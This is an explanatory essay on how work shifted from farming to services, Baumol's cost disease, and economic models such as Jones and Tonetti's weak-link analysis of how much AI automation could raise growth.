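# The shift of work from farms to services as a precedent for advanced AI

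## What happened to work as economies moved from farming to services?

Structural transformation is the movement of labor, output and spending among agriculture, manufacturing and services as an economy grows. The share of American workers who farm fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to under 2 percent today, and most workers are now in services. Nearly every country that has become rich has gone through some version of this change.

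The three sectors are broad groups of industries. Agriculture includes fishing and forestry as well as farming. Services include shops, restaurants, transport, banks, schools, hospitals and government. "Manufacturing", in this literature, loosely covers everything else, including mines, construction and power companies as well as factories. Economists usually measure a sector's output by its value added, which is the value of its output minus the cost of what it bought from other sectors. A bakery's value added excludes the cost of its flour, so adding up value added across all sectors gives a country's total output (GDP) without counting the flour twice.

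In his Nobel lecture, *Modern Economic Growth*, Kuznets (1971) listed six characteristics of the growth that began in the late eighteenth century. The first was fast growth in both output per person and population, and the second was fast growth in productivity. Third, the structure of the economy changed quickly. Fourth, society and its outlook changed, for instance through urbanization and secularization. Fifth, rich countries reached out to the rest of the world. Sixth, the spread of growth was limited, and countries with three-quarters of the world's people remained well short of what modern technology allowed. Kuznets counted the move from small personal businesses to large impersonal firms as structural change, along with shifts between sectors.

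Growth theorists long concentrated on a different set of regularities, the Kaldor facts, named after the economist Nicholas Kaldor. These describe stability in the economy as a whole. Output and the capital stock grow at roughly constant rates, while the ratio of capital to output, the return on capital and capital's share of income show no long-run trend. Capital's share is RK/Y, where K is the capital stock, R is the payment per unit of capital and Y is total output. The remainder, 1 − RK/Y, is the labor share, the part of national income that pays for work.

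Total output grows fairly steadily while the work behind it changes almost completely. Fitting both facts into one model is difficult. In *Growth and Structural Transformation*, Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013) found that a model can combine exactly steady growth with shifting sectors only under strict conditions, and that a model which meets those conditions misses many of the facts. They advise economists to use models in which growth is only approximately steady.

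### The record in ten countries

A standard account of this shift appears in a survey by Herrendorf and colleagues, who plotted each sector's share of employment and value added against GDP per person. Their data cover Belgium, Finland, France, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. As income rises, agriculture's share falls and services' share rises on both measures. Manufacturing's share rises at first and later falls.

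Manufacturing's share of value added peaks at a similar income in different places, when GDP per person is roughly $8,100 in 1990 international dollars, a unit that adjusts for price differences between countries. The rise of services speeds up at about the same income. Herrendorf and colleagues found the same threshold in United Nations accounts for a much larger group of rich and poor countries between 1970 and 2007. The rise and fall is less clear for jobs in the wider data. Manufacturing's share of employment climbs steeply in poor countries, then flattens, and declines only a little at high incomes.

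Services were never negligible, even in very poor economies. Their lowest shares in the ten-country record are around 10 percent of employment and 20 percent of value added. The survey also cites evidence that about a fifth of workers in fourteenth-century England were in services.

### Employment, value added and spending

A sector's apparent size depends on the measure used. Employment shares measure workers or hours, value-added shares measure what each sector contributes to production, and consumption shares measure what households spend on each kind of final product.

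Herrendorf and colleagues explain the difference with a cotton shirt. Suppose it sells for $30, of which $3 pays the cotton grower, $12 the mill and the clothing factory, and $15 the wholesaler and the shop. A shirt is a good, so consumption statistics record $30 of spending on manufacturing. Value-added statistics record $3 for agriculture, $12 for manufacturing and $15 for services. Both are right, but someone who used only the consumption statistics would miss the services, which make up half the shirt's price.

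Employment and value added can diverge as well. A simple identity connects them:

sector's share of value added = sector's share of employment × (value added per worker in the sector ÷ value added per worker in the whole economy)

The survey cites Kuznets's finding that in the early United States, services' share of workers rose considerably while their share of value added hardly moved. Value added per service worker must therefore have fallen relative to the national average. The two shares also differ in poor countries, where agriculture's share of employment is far above its share of value added because the average farm worker produces much less than the average worker in other sectors. Head counts also don't account for differences in hours and skills between sectors.

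Manufacturing's measured share of an economy also depends on whether output is valued at constant or current prices. Between 1970 and 2007, South Korean manufacturing grew to about half of all value added at constant prices, well above the level in other rich countries. At current prices, its share leveled off near the maximum in those countries, so manufactured goods must have become much cheaper relative to everything else. The share of Korean household spending that went to manufactured goods stayed nearly flat throughout this rapid growth. What a country makes can differ from what its households buy because some goods are exported or used for investment.

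Measures of production and spending show much the same broad shift in the United States and Britain since 1900. The choice of measure matters more for quantifying the causes of the shift or inferring changes in jobs from changes in output.

### How long the exit from farming took

*Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2026) reports that the farm share of workers in today's advanced economies fell from roughly 70 percent in 1800 to under 5 percent. In the United States, the share fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to under 2 percent now, shrinking by around 2.4 percent a year. Measured in percentage points of the workforce, most of the decline came early. Herrendorf and colleagues, discussing a study of the United States since 1800 in their 2013 survey, note that almost all of the decline was over by 1950, which means it took about a century and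 a half.

Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, measured how fast work moved out of farming in recent decades, using census and labor-survey data on men aged 25 to 59 in 52 countries. The share of these men in farming fell by 2.11 percent a year on average. This is a percentage of the share itself, so a share of 40 percent would fall to about 39.2 percent after a year. At this pace the share halves in 33 years, nearly the length of a working life. The rate was 3.41 percent in high-income countries, which halves the share in about 20 years, and 1.41 percent in low-income countries, which halves it in almost 50.

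The share of workers in farming can fall because farmers leave for other jobs, or because fewer young people take up farming as older farmers retire. In Brazil it fell mostly because farmers left, with a large part of each birth cohort moving out of agriculture during its working life. In Indonesia, cohorts showed no systematic movement out of farming as they aged, but each new cohort had fewer farmers than the one before.

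To separate these movements across all 52 countries, Porzio and colleagues modeled each cohort's farm share as the sum of a year effect, common to everyone working in that year, and a cohort effect, which stays with people born at the same time. By this calculation, new cohorts account for 56 percent of the decline. That probably overstates their part, because older farmers may find it hard to change jobs whatever their birth year, and the calculation treats their immobility as a trait of the cohort. When Porzio and colleagues allow for age, the figure drops to 38 percent. This lower estimate depends on their assumption that age makes no difference in the first few years of work. They need an assumption because a person's age follows from the birth year and the calendar year, so data alone cannot separate the effects of all three.

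Schoellman and Hobijn (2017), in *Structural Transformation by Cohort*, studied shifts between sectors generally in 47 countries and estimated that more than half of the movement happens between cohorts. Among people already at work, half of the movement takes place by age 30 and most of it by 40. Vindas Quesada (2019), in *Essays on Economic Growth and Structural Transformation*, reports related work with the same two economists, who take the pattern as a sign that changing sector is costly. Surprisingly, these costs speed up the transformation in their model, because young workers foresee which industries will grow and start their careers there. Most of the effect of the costs appears in relative wages.

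Between two-fifths and a little over half of the shift out of farming seems to have happened without farmers changing jobs. The slow pace helped, because over several decades much of a decline can come through older workers retiring and new workers choosing other jobs. The same decline within ten years would fall mainly on people already in the occupation. Even the slow decline caused trouble. Kuznets observed that growth lowers the relative position of one group after another, including farmers, although everyone's income may be rising. He counted the American Civil War among the conflicts that followed.

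### Countries that developed later

Manufacturing has peaked earlier and at a lower level in many countries that began to industrialize after the Second World War. The economist Dani Rodrik called this "premature deindustrialization". *Heterogeneous Paths of Industrialization* (Huneeus and Rogerson, 2020) compares employment in 18 countries that had passed their manufacturing peak by about 2010. The table shows ten of them.

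| Country | Manufacturing's share of workers at its peak | Agriculture's share of workers at that time |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 17% | 41% |
| Indonesia | 19% | 44% |
| Peru | 20% | 44% |
| Brazil | 23% | 35% |
| Mexico | 28% | 21% |
| Japan | 33% | 12% |
| South Korea | 34% | 18% |
| France | 38% | 14% |
| Italy | 39% | 18% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 18% |

In Indonesia and Peru, manufacturing's share of employment peaked while more than two in five workers still farmed. After that, workers who left agriculture went, on balance, into services. Across the 18 countries, those that peaked earlier in the move out of farming tended to peak at a lower share (correlation 0.76). Colombia fits this pattern badly, because its manufacturing share peaked at only 20 percent when agriculture's had already fallen to 19 percent. In China, India and Thailand, manufacturing's share had not clearly peaked when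 the data ended.

Whether this is bad news depends on an old belief that workers who leave farms should go into factories. Kaldor gave this belief its best-known form in 1967. On this view, factories have both high productivity and fast productivity growth, so a worker who moves there raises average output at once and keeps raising it as the factories improve. Rodrik supplied evidence in 2013, using figures from UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency. He found that manufacturing productivity in poor countries tends to catch up with that in rich ones by 2 to 3 percent a year, whatever the country's other characteristics.

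Herrendorf and colleagues reassessed that finding in 2026 with newer data for 68 countries from 1990 to 2018. Their test is a regression:

Δ log(LPⱼₜ) = α + β log(LPⱼ,ₜ₋₁) + Dₜ + εⱼₜ

Here LPⱼₜ is output per worker in country j and year t, and Dₜ captures whatever affects all countries in a given year. A negative β means that countries that start behind grow faster. The estimate for manufacturing was −0.0015, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for market services, which include trade, transport, finance and business services, was −0.0059 and clearly different from zero. This is still slow enough that a country would have gone from a tenth of the leader's productivity in 1990 to only about 14 percent in 2018.

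Moving workers from farms to factories does not bring a larger immediate gain than moving them to services. In 1990, poor countries trailed rich ones in productivity by similar margins in manufacturing and market services, but by 2018 the gap was smaller in services. Among the 31 poorest countries, the size of the manufacturing workforce in 1990 had almost no correlation with later productivity growth.

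The paper attributes much of its disagreement with Rodrik to gaps in the UNIDO surveys, which often omit small and unregistered firms. Registered firms also probably do not report workers they employ off the books. In more than 40 percent of the 30 countries where coverage could be checked, the surveys covered less than half of manufacturing employment on average. Coverage also changed over time, and where it shrank, measured productivity tended to rise faster. For 48 countries in both datasets, the UNIDO figures show poor countries catching up between 1995 and 2005, while the newer figures show them falling further behind. Without the countries whose coverage had fallen by nine percentage points or more, the catch-up in the UNIDO data was no longer statistically significant.

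This is a strong objection to the claim that factories have had a special role in recent decades. But the data begin in 1990, so they can't show whether factories mattered more when Britain or South Korea industrialized. In *New Views of Structural Transformation*, Gollin and Kaboski (2024) point out that economists used "developed" and "industrialized" as synonyms for much of the twentieth century, and that this usage now looks dated. The richest economies mostly produce services, and they have kept growing with little evident change in the long-run trend.

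Economists thinking about AI look to this history because farming once employed most people, then shrank to a small share of the economy while total output kept growing. They use it to reason about how fast an economy can grow when some of its work still needs people, and where those people would work. They disagree about whether AI will move workers into other jobs as farm machinery did.

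## Why did workers move toward the sectors where productivity grew slowly?

When farmers or manufacturers can produce the same output with fewer people, some of their workers can move to other jobs, unless customers buy enough extra output to keep them all employed. Economists explain where those workers go by two changes in what people buy. The income effect is the change that comes from being richer when prices stay the same. The price effect is the change in how people divide their spending when some products become cheaper relative to others.

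When a family's income doubles, it may buy better food, but it doesn't eat twice as much, and most of the extra money goes to other things. Demand for services such as travel, schooling and medical care has no comparable limit. The income elasticity of a product is the percentage change in purchases when income rises by one percent. A product with an elasticity below one takes a shrinking share of the budget as people get richer.

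Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, built a growth model that includes both effects. For the average country and year in their data, they estimate an income elasticity of 0.56 for agriculture, 1.03 for manufacturing and 1.14 for services. These figures change as a country develops. In 2000 the elasticity for manufactured goods was 1.15 in Tanzania and 0.95 in the Netherlands, which helps explain why manufacturing's share of the economy rises in poor countries and falls in rich ones.

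### How the price effect moves workers

The price effect depends on differences in productivity. Suppose labor is the only input, and let A_g and A_s be output per worker in goods and in services. Workers can change sector, so both sectors pay the same wage, w. If firms compete, each product sells for the cost of the labor in it:

p_g = w/A_g and p_s = w/A_s, so p_s/p_g = A_g/A_s

If productivity doubles in goods and stands still in services, services become twice as expensive relative to goods. The response of buyers depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily one product replaces another when relative prices change. If ε is constant, the ratio of service output to goods output is

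Y_s/Y_g = k (p_s/p_g)^(−ε)

where k reflects tastes. Each sector needs Y/A workers, so the ratio of service workers to goods workers is

L_s/L_g = (Y_s/Y_g) × (A_g/A_s) = k (A_g/A_s)^(1−ε)

When goods productivity rises, each unit of goods takes less labor, which moves workers toward services. Goods also become cheaper, so people buy more of them, which draws workers back. Workers move toward services on balance if ε, the elasticity of substitution between goods and services, is below one (the two are complements), and toward goods if it is above one (they are substitutes).

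Suppose each sector starts with half of all workers. Goods productivity then rises fourfold, while service productivity does not change.

| ε | Services' share of workers afterward | Goods output (1 at the start) | Service output (1 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20% | 6.4 | 0.4 |

With ε = 0.5, the ratio of service to goods workers doubles, because 4^0.5 = 2. Services then employ two thirds of workers, and goods output rises to about 2.7 times its original level with a third fewer workers. With ε = 2, the ratio falls to a quarter and services employ only one fifth of workers. So we can't predict from fast productivity growth alone whether a sector will gain or lose workers.

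This formula assumes that rich and poor people divide their budgets the same way at given prices. Models that add the income effect multiply the right-hand side by a term such as C^δ, where C is real consumption and δ is positive if services have the higher income elasticity. With ε below one and δ positive, the price and income effects both move workers into services.

### Why jobs in an industry can grow and then shrink

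With a constant ε, steady productivity growth in goods moves workers in only one direction, but many manufacturing industries gained workers for decades before they lost them. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, studied the American cotton textile, steel and car industries. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more people. Much later, between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from more than 300,000 to 16,000 in broadwoven fabrics and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in primary steel. Imports took some of these jobs, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

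Bessen explains the shift by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in purchases when the price falls by one percent. If productivity rises by one percent and the price falls by as much, the percentage change in employment equals the elasticity minus one. Bessen's rough estimates of the elasticity fall from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton textiles, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. By these estimates, a one percent rise in productivity added about 1.1 percent to textile employment in 1810 and removed almost 1 percent in 1995.

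Demand would become less responsive to price as cloth got cheaper because people value some uses of cloth more than others. They will pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but they buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. A price cut makes many new uses worth paying for when cloth is expensive, but few when it is already cheap.

The model fits the history of consumption very closely, but a close fit is easy to get when most of the series trend over time. The timing is better evidence, because rising incomes alone would not explain why each increase came when it did. Cotton consumption soared after American mills adopted the power loom in 1814, steel consumption grew after the Bessemer process arrived in 1856, and car sales took off after Henry Ford's assembly line began in 1913.

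Cheap steel could replace wood and stone, which are also goods, but goods as a whole can gain customers only by drawing them from services. The high early elasticities therefore do not show that goods as a whole were close substitutes for services.

Bessen applies the model to AI only for the following ten or twenty years, and only where machines do part of a job. If machines do all of it, extra demand creates no work for people in that occupation. Complete automation of an occupation was rare in the past. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation.

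### Income or prices: the estimates

Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013), in *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation*, estimated both effects for the United States between 1947 and 2010, and got different answers from household spending and from value added. They assumed that households get satisfaction u from the three sectors' products as follows:

u = [Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) (cᵢ + c̄ᵢ)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

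Here cᵢ is consumption from sector i and ωᵢ is its weight. The constants c̄ᵢ create the income effect. A negative constant for food acts as a minimum amount that people must eat, and a positive one for services means that poor households can get by with few of them. If the constants are zero, σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is written ε in the employment formula.

When sectors are measured by household spending, the estimate of σ is 0.85 and the income effect dominates. Herrendorf and colleagues held relative prices at their 1947 values and let total spending rise as it did, and the model still reproduced most of the shift in spending shares. Price changes alone would have moved the shares in the wrong direction. When sectors are measured by value added, the estimate of σ is 0.002, which is not statistically different from zero. Prices then matter much more, but neither the price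 effect nor the income effect can account for the shift alone.

The two results describe the same economy. In spending statistics, groceries count as agriculture and restaurant meals count as services, and people readily switch between the two. In value-added statistics, the farm's contribution to both counts as agriculture, so this switching doesn't appear in the estimate. Much of the income effect disappears too, because the same farm products go into plain meals and expensive ones.

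The elasticity in the employment formula therefore has to match the measure of productivity. In the fourfold example, an elasticity of 0.85 would raise services' share of workers from 50 to only 55 percent, while an elasticity of zero would raise it to 80 percent. Sector productivity normally means value added per worker, which calls for the lower elasticity.

A drawback of the constants c̄ᵢ is that they shrink relative to spending as people get richer, so the income effect fades by assumption. In the spending estimates, the food minimum falls from 17 percent of total consumption in 1947 to 4 percent in 2010. Comin and colleagues instead chose a demand function in which income elasticities differ between sectors at every level of income. They estimated it using postwar data from 39 countries, including Ghana, Taiwan and the United States, by relating changes in each country's employment to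 its income and relative prices.

Comin and colleagues find that income alone accounts for 98 percent of the predicted change in agricultural employment relative to manufacturing, and prices for 2 percent. For services relative to manufacturing, income accounts for 84 percent and prices for 27 percent. The services figures add up to more than 100 percent because income and prices moved together. Crediting the whole overlap to prices leaves 73 percent for income, which is the basis for the paper's main claim that income effects account for over 73 percent of structural change.

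That is a share of what the model predicts, and the model accounts for only 29 percent of the variation in employment shares around each country's own averages, compared with 14 percent for a model with fixed minimum needs. The elasticity estimates are broadly similar when they use value added instead of employment, so the choice of measure does not explain all of the disagreement with the American study.

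Estimates of how much income and prices each contributed also depend heavily on the assumed form of demand. The economist Timo Boppart used a demand function in which the price elasticity of services declines as the economy grows, and found that income and prices contributed about equally in the United States. Comin and colleagues generated artificial data from their own model and analyzed them with Boppart's function. It attributed four times as much of the change to prices as their own function did. This test can't establish which function describes real households.

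The two studies agree more on the direction of the price and income effects than on their relative size. Both find that goods and services are complements and that demand for services rises faster with income than demand for goods. The relative size of the effects would matter if productivity began to grow as fast in services as in goods, because the price effect would stop but the income effect would keep moving workers into services.

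### Baumol's cost disease

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, argued that this movement of workers slows the growth of the whole economy. He divided activities by the role of labor in them. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can keep reducing those hours. In teaching and live music, customers pay for the labor itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce it.

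Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or fewer people would become musicians. Since their output per hour does not rise, each concert costs more relative to factory goods. Cost disease begins this way. Sectors with slow productivity growth become relatively expensive, and they can slow growth in the whole economy as they absorb more labor and spending. Baumol used cost disease to explain why city governments, which mostly provide services, kept needing more money even under reforming mayors.

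Some services shrink instead as their costs rise. Baumol's examples include grand houses with large staffs, handmade furniture and tailored clothes, which became small luxury trades or nearly vanished. The slowdown in growth occurs only when people keep buying despite the higher costs, as they do with education.

Baumol worked out the case in which the ratio of service output to goods output stays constant, which corresponds to ε = 0. If productivity grows at rate r in goods and not at all in services, total output grows at

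r / (1 + K e^(rt))

where t is time and K depends on the starting position. Since 1/(1 + K e^(rt)) is also goods' share of workers, the growth rate is simply r times that share. With 3 percent growth in goods productivity, the economy grows by 1.5 percent a year while goods employ half of workers, and by 1 percent when they employ a third. In Baumol's case that decline takes about 23 years. With ε = 0.5 it takes about 47. Growth eventually approaches zero, although output never falls and people can afford more of both products throughout.

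### How much growth has slowed

In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus checked these claims against data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Relative prices rose in industries with stagnant technology, and their output fell relative to the rest of the economy. Buyers therefore did respond to the higher prices, and the ratio of outputs changed, whereas Baumol's extreme case holds it constant.

*Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022) estimates how much this shift slowed growth, using data on 63 American industries from 1949 to 2019. It compares actual productivity growth with what growth would have been if every industry had kept its share of value added from around 1950. Total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labor and capital, grew by 0.57 percent a year. With fixed shares it would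 have grown by 0.81 percent, so structural change reduced growth by 0.24 percentage points a year. As a result, TFP in 2019 was 1.49 times its 1949 level instead of 1.76 times. Structural change reduced labor productivity growth by less, 0.16 points a year, partly because many of the industries with slow productivity growth had high output per worker.

The loss of TFP growth was greatest in the 1980s, at 0.48 percentage points a year, and had fallen to 0.13 by the 2010s. These accounting figures take each industry's productivity growth as given, although an industry might have developed differently if it had stayed large.

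Duernecker and colleagues split services into a progressive group, where labor productivity grew by 2.35 percent a year after 1947, and a stagnant group, where it grew by 0.33 percent. In goods, it grew by 2.05 percent. If each sector keeps its average growth rate from 1999 to 2019, they project that aggregate labor productivity growth will slow from 0.81 percent a year between 2019 and 2039 to 0.74 percent between 2069 and 2089. Even if productivity in stagnant services doesn't grow, they project that aggregate growth will slow only from 0.73 to 0.65 percent.

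On this account, much of the damage to productivity growth has already happened. Goods fell from 45 percent of value added in 1947 to 20 percent in 2019, and the model projects a further fall of only 9 percentage points by 2089. Within services, the share of stagnant services hardly changes. Demand for them grows as incomes rise, but their rising prices lead buyers to switch to progressive services, which the model treats as substitutes.

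The second part of this explanation is less secure. The elasticity of substitution between the two groups is only 1.029, and a model that sets it at exactly one fits the national data almost as well. Household budgets give clearer evidence that it is above one. The result may not hold outside the United States. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) expect the loss to fade quickly in the United States but not in Europe, where stagnant services have expanded a great deal.

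### Are services still stagnant?

Baumol counted retailing among the stagnant activities. He conceded that self-service and supermarkets had raised its productivity, but said that by its nature it "does not allow for constant and cumulative increases in productivity". Recent American figures contradict this. The table shows labor productivity growth for 2000 to 2024, from Rodrik (2026), *The Quiet Revolution in Services*, alongside the longer record.

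| Industry | Growth per year, 2000–2024 (Rodrik) | Growth per year, 1947–2019 (Duernecker and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 4.4% | 2.84% |
| Restaurants and other food service | 3.0% | −0.50% |
| Retail trade | 2.9% | 2.12% |
| Accommodation | 2.1% | 1.04% |
| Manufacturing | 0.2% | 2.05% (all goods) |

Retail and wholesale trade were never stagnant by the postwar measure, and since 2000 their productivity has grown much faster than manufacturing's. Rodrik cites the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, who credit digital technology and new ways of organizing firms, which let the most productive companies expand into local markets that smaller, less efficient businesses used to serve.

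The restaurant figures are harder to reconcile. The periods differ, and Duernecker and colleagues adjust labor for skill. They also warn that statistics can miss improvements in quality. For example, if people switch to better restaurants with more staff per meal, measured productivity may fall even though actual productivity does not.

Manufacturing's share of American jobs has kept falling since 2000, even though the price effect should have moved workers from retail to manufacturing. With ε = 0.5, the gap between productivity growth of 2.9 percent a year in retail and 0.2 percent in manufacturing would have cut retail employment relative to manufacturing by about 27 percent over the 24 years. The income effect may explain part of manufacturing's falling share, and so may imports, which the formula leaves out.

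Rodrik's figures leave out the services that best fit Baumol's description. In the postwar data, labor productivity grew 0.65 percent a year in education, 0.11 percent in hospitals and nursing homes, and not at all in state and local government. Output in these fields is also hard to measure.

Whether an industry is progressive or stagnant is less fixed than Baumol believed. He thought an activity's technology largely determined its group, but when Duernecker and colleagues compared 1947–1983 with 1983–2019, 15 of 37 service industries had changed groups. Four had become progressive and eleven stagnant, and together the fifteen produced about a fifth of the value added in services.

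## How much can AI raise growth if some work still needs people?

Baumol's argument applies to the tasks within an industry as well as to whole industries. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) treat AI as the latest stage of automation that began at least 200 years ago, and study how growth changes as machines take over more tasks. If the tasks are complements, growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", however productive everything else becomes.

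Economists call a task a weak link if production cannot do without it, so a shortage of it limits total output. In 1993, Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on this idea. He named the theory after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

### How labor could keep its share of income

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, machines do a fraction β of all tasks and people do the rest. Capital K spreads evenly over the machines' tasks, and labor L over the human ones. Income then divides as follows:

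capital's share ÷ labor's share = (β/(1−β))^(1/σ) × (L/K)^((1−σ)/σ)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which the model assumes is below one. Automation raises β, which raises capital's share. But capital also accumulates, which makes the output of automated tasks cheaper. Buyers don't buy enough more to offset the lower prices, so this accumulation lowers capital's share.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines go from doing 90 percent of tasks to 95 percent. The first term rises about 4.5-fold. If capital per worker also rises 4.5-fold, the two effects cancel, and people earn the same share of national income from half as many tasks.

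Aghion and colleagues model a case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Output grows steadily, and labor still earns about two thirds of income even as its share of tasks approaches zero. Sectors that automated early, such as farming, shrink as a share of GDP because their prices fall. These results fit the historical record, but the economists chose the pace of automation that produces them. A faster pace would raise capital's share, and they say too little is known about automation to predict whether its spread or the fall in prices will have the larger effect.

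### Computers as a parallel to farming

Computing power has become abundant, much as food did. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that each of us has 100 million times more transistors on a desktop computer than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

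Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tracked the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers as a return. It rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. The price of computing fell so fast that businesses now use far more of it but spend a smaller share of their income on it. A model in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another (σ below one) predicts this decline for tasks that computers already do. If AI takes over many new tasks, its share of income could still rise.

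### The gain from infinite productivity in some tasks

Jones and Tonetti use an extreme case to show how much weak links could matter. They divide all tasks into a group a, where machines become infinitely productive, and a group r, where nothing changes. Total output Y depends on the output of both groups:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = αₐ Yₐ^((σ−1)/σ) + αᵣ Yᵣ^((σ−1)/σ)

The weights αₐ and αᵣ reflect the importance of each group. Since σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. When Yₐ becomes infinite, its term therefore falls to zero, which leaves a new level of output, Y′:

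Y′ = αᵣ^(σ/(σ−1)) Yᵣ

This is finite. To compare it with the old level, let s be the share of all costs that went to group a before the change. In competitive markets the other group's share is

1 − s = αᵣ (Yᵣ/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the ratio of new output to old:

Y′/Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, accounts for a third of GDP, or half of what labor earns. The table shows how much GDP would rise in each case.

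| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| Cognitive work (s = one third) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

The formula's result for cognitive work depends so heavily on the elasticity σ that, without a precise estimate of σ, it can support almost any forecast. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. They cite estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor that mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that σ must be lower because those estimates include substitution from firms automating more tasks. Jones's published essay uses a larger cost share for cognitive work, one half, and also finds a gain of 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. With that share, the formula gives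 the same gain when σ is 0.2.

These are one-time gains, so they would raise growth only temporarily. In slides from January, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that the 50 percent gain, if it arrived within a decade, could raise annual growth by about 5 percentage points during that time.

The formula also holds the output of the other tasks fixed, so displaced workers add nothing there. If all the resources in group a could move to the remaining tasks and be equally productive, the exponent would be 1/(1−σ), and the gain for cognitive work at σ = 0.3 would be 78 percent. Programmers can't all become electricians or nurses quickly, so the short-run gain is probably closer to 19 percent, but the higher figure becomes more relevant over decades.

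Weak links delay AI's benefits more than its harms. Strengthening one link adds little while others hold production back, but breaking one can stop production altogether. Jones warns that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Automation since 1950

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti estimated how much automation contributed to past growth. In their model TFP growth has two parts:

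TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

The baseline combines people's improvement at individual tasks with any gains unrelated to automation. To separate the two parts, the economists needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each sector has always needed and estimate how far machines did each one in different decades. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did.

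Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, at least 87 percent of TFP growth through 2023 would not have happened. Better machines would have made those tasks very cheap, but the tasks still done by people would have limited overall growth.

Farming depended less on new automation. Its TFP grew by 3.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2021, and freezing automation in 1950 would have removed at least 28 percent of that growth. Capital already earned a large part of farm income, so improvements to existing machines continued to raise productivity. Up to 1.5 percentage points of the yearly growth came from the baseline.

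### Two simulations of future growth

For their simulations, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output pays for research, which produces ideas that make machines better. Machines then take over more tasks, including research tasks, and the higher output pays for still more research.

The first simulation continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with constant growth. The results for the next 75 years are almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 percent of tasks forever.

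The second simulation assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is near 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people still do some essential tasks. If they do, growth eventually drops to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. No real economy can have infinite income, but the model produces it because it has no fixed supply of land or energy to stop the acceleration.

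There is also a middle case, in which the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it. The outcome then depends on Φ, a measure of how strongly automation feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1−σ)) / g

Here h is the rate at which people improve, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth rate of total output, 3 percent. Growth explodes if Φ is above one and settles at nΦ/(1−Φ) if it is below one, where n is population growth, set at 1 percent. Φ is 0.95 in the first simulation and about 2 in the second. A value of 0.95 implies eventual growth of 19 percent a year, but the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly.

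The numbers above come from a March 2026 draft and have changed between versions. In the January version, σ was 0.5, Φ was 1.40, and growth eventually exploded even when past patterns continued. Jones's (2026) slides for a May talk, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, showed growth reaching 13 percent in the fast simulation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July blog post that disputes the forecasts, gives the year as 2040 and σ as 0.2.

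### Doubts about the automation rate

In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti acknowledged that the ChatGPT estimates are the key "weak link" in their results. Halving the automation rate cuts machines' estimated lead over people in private business from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which nearly removes the main finding. The baseline would then explain 1.1 of the 1.2 points of yearly TFP growth.

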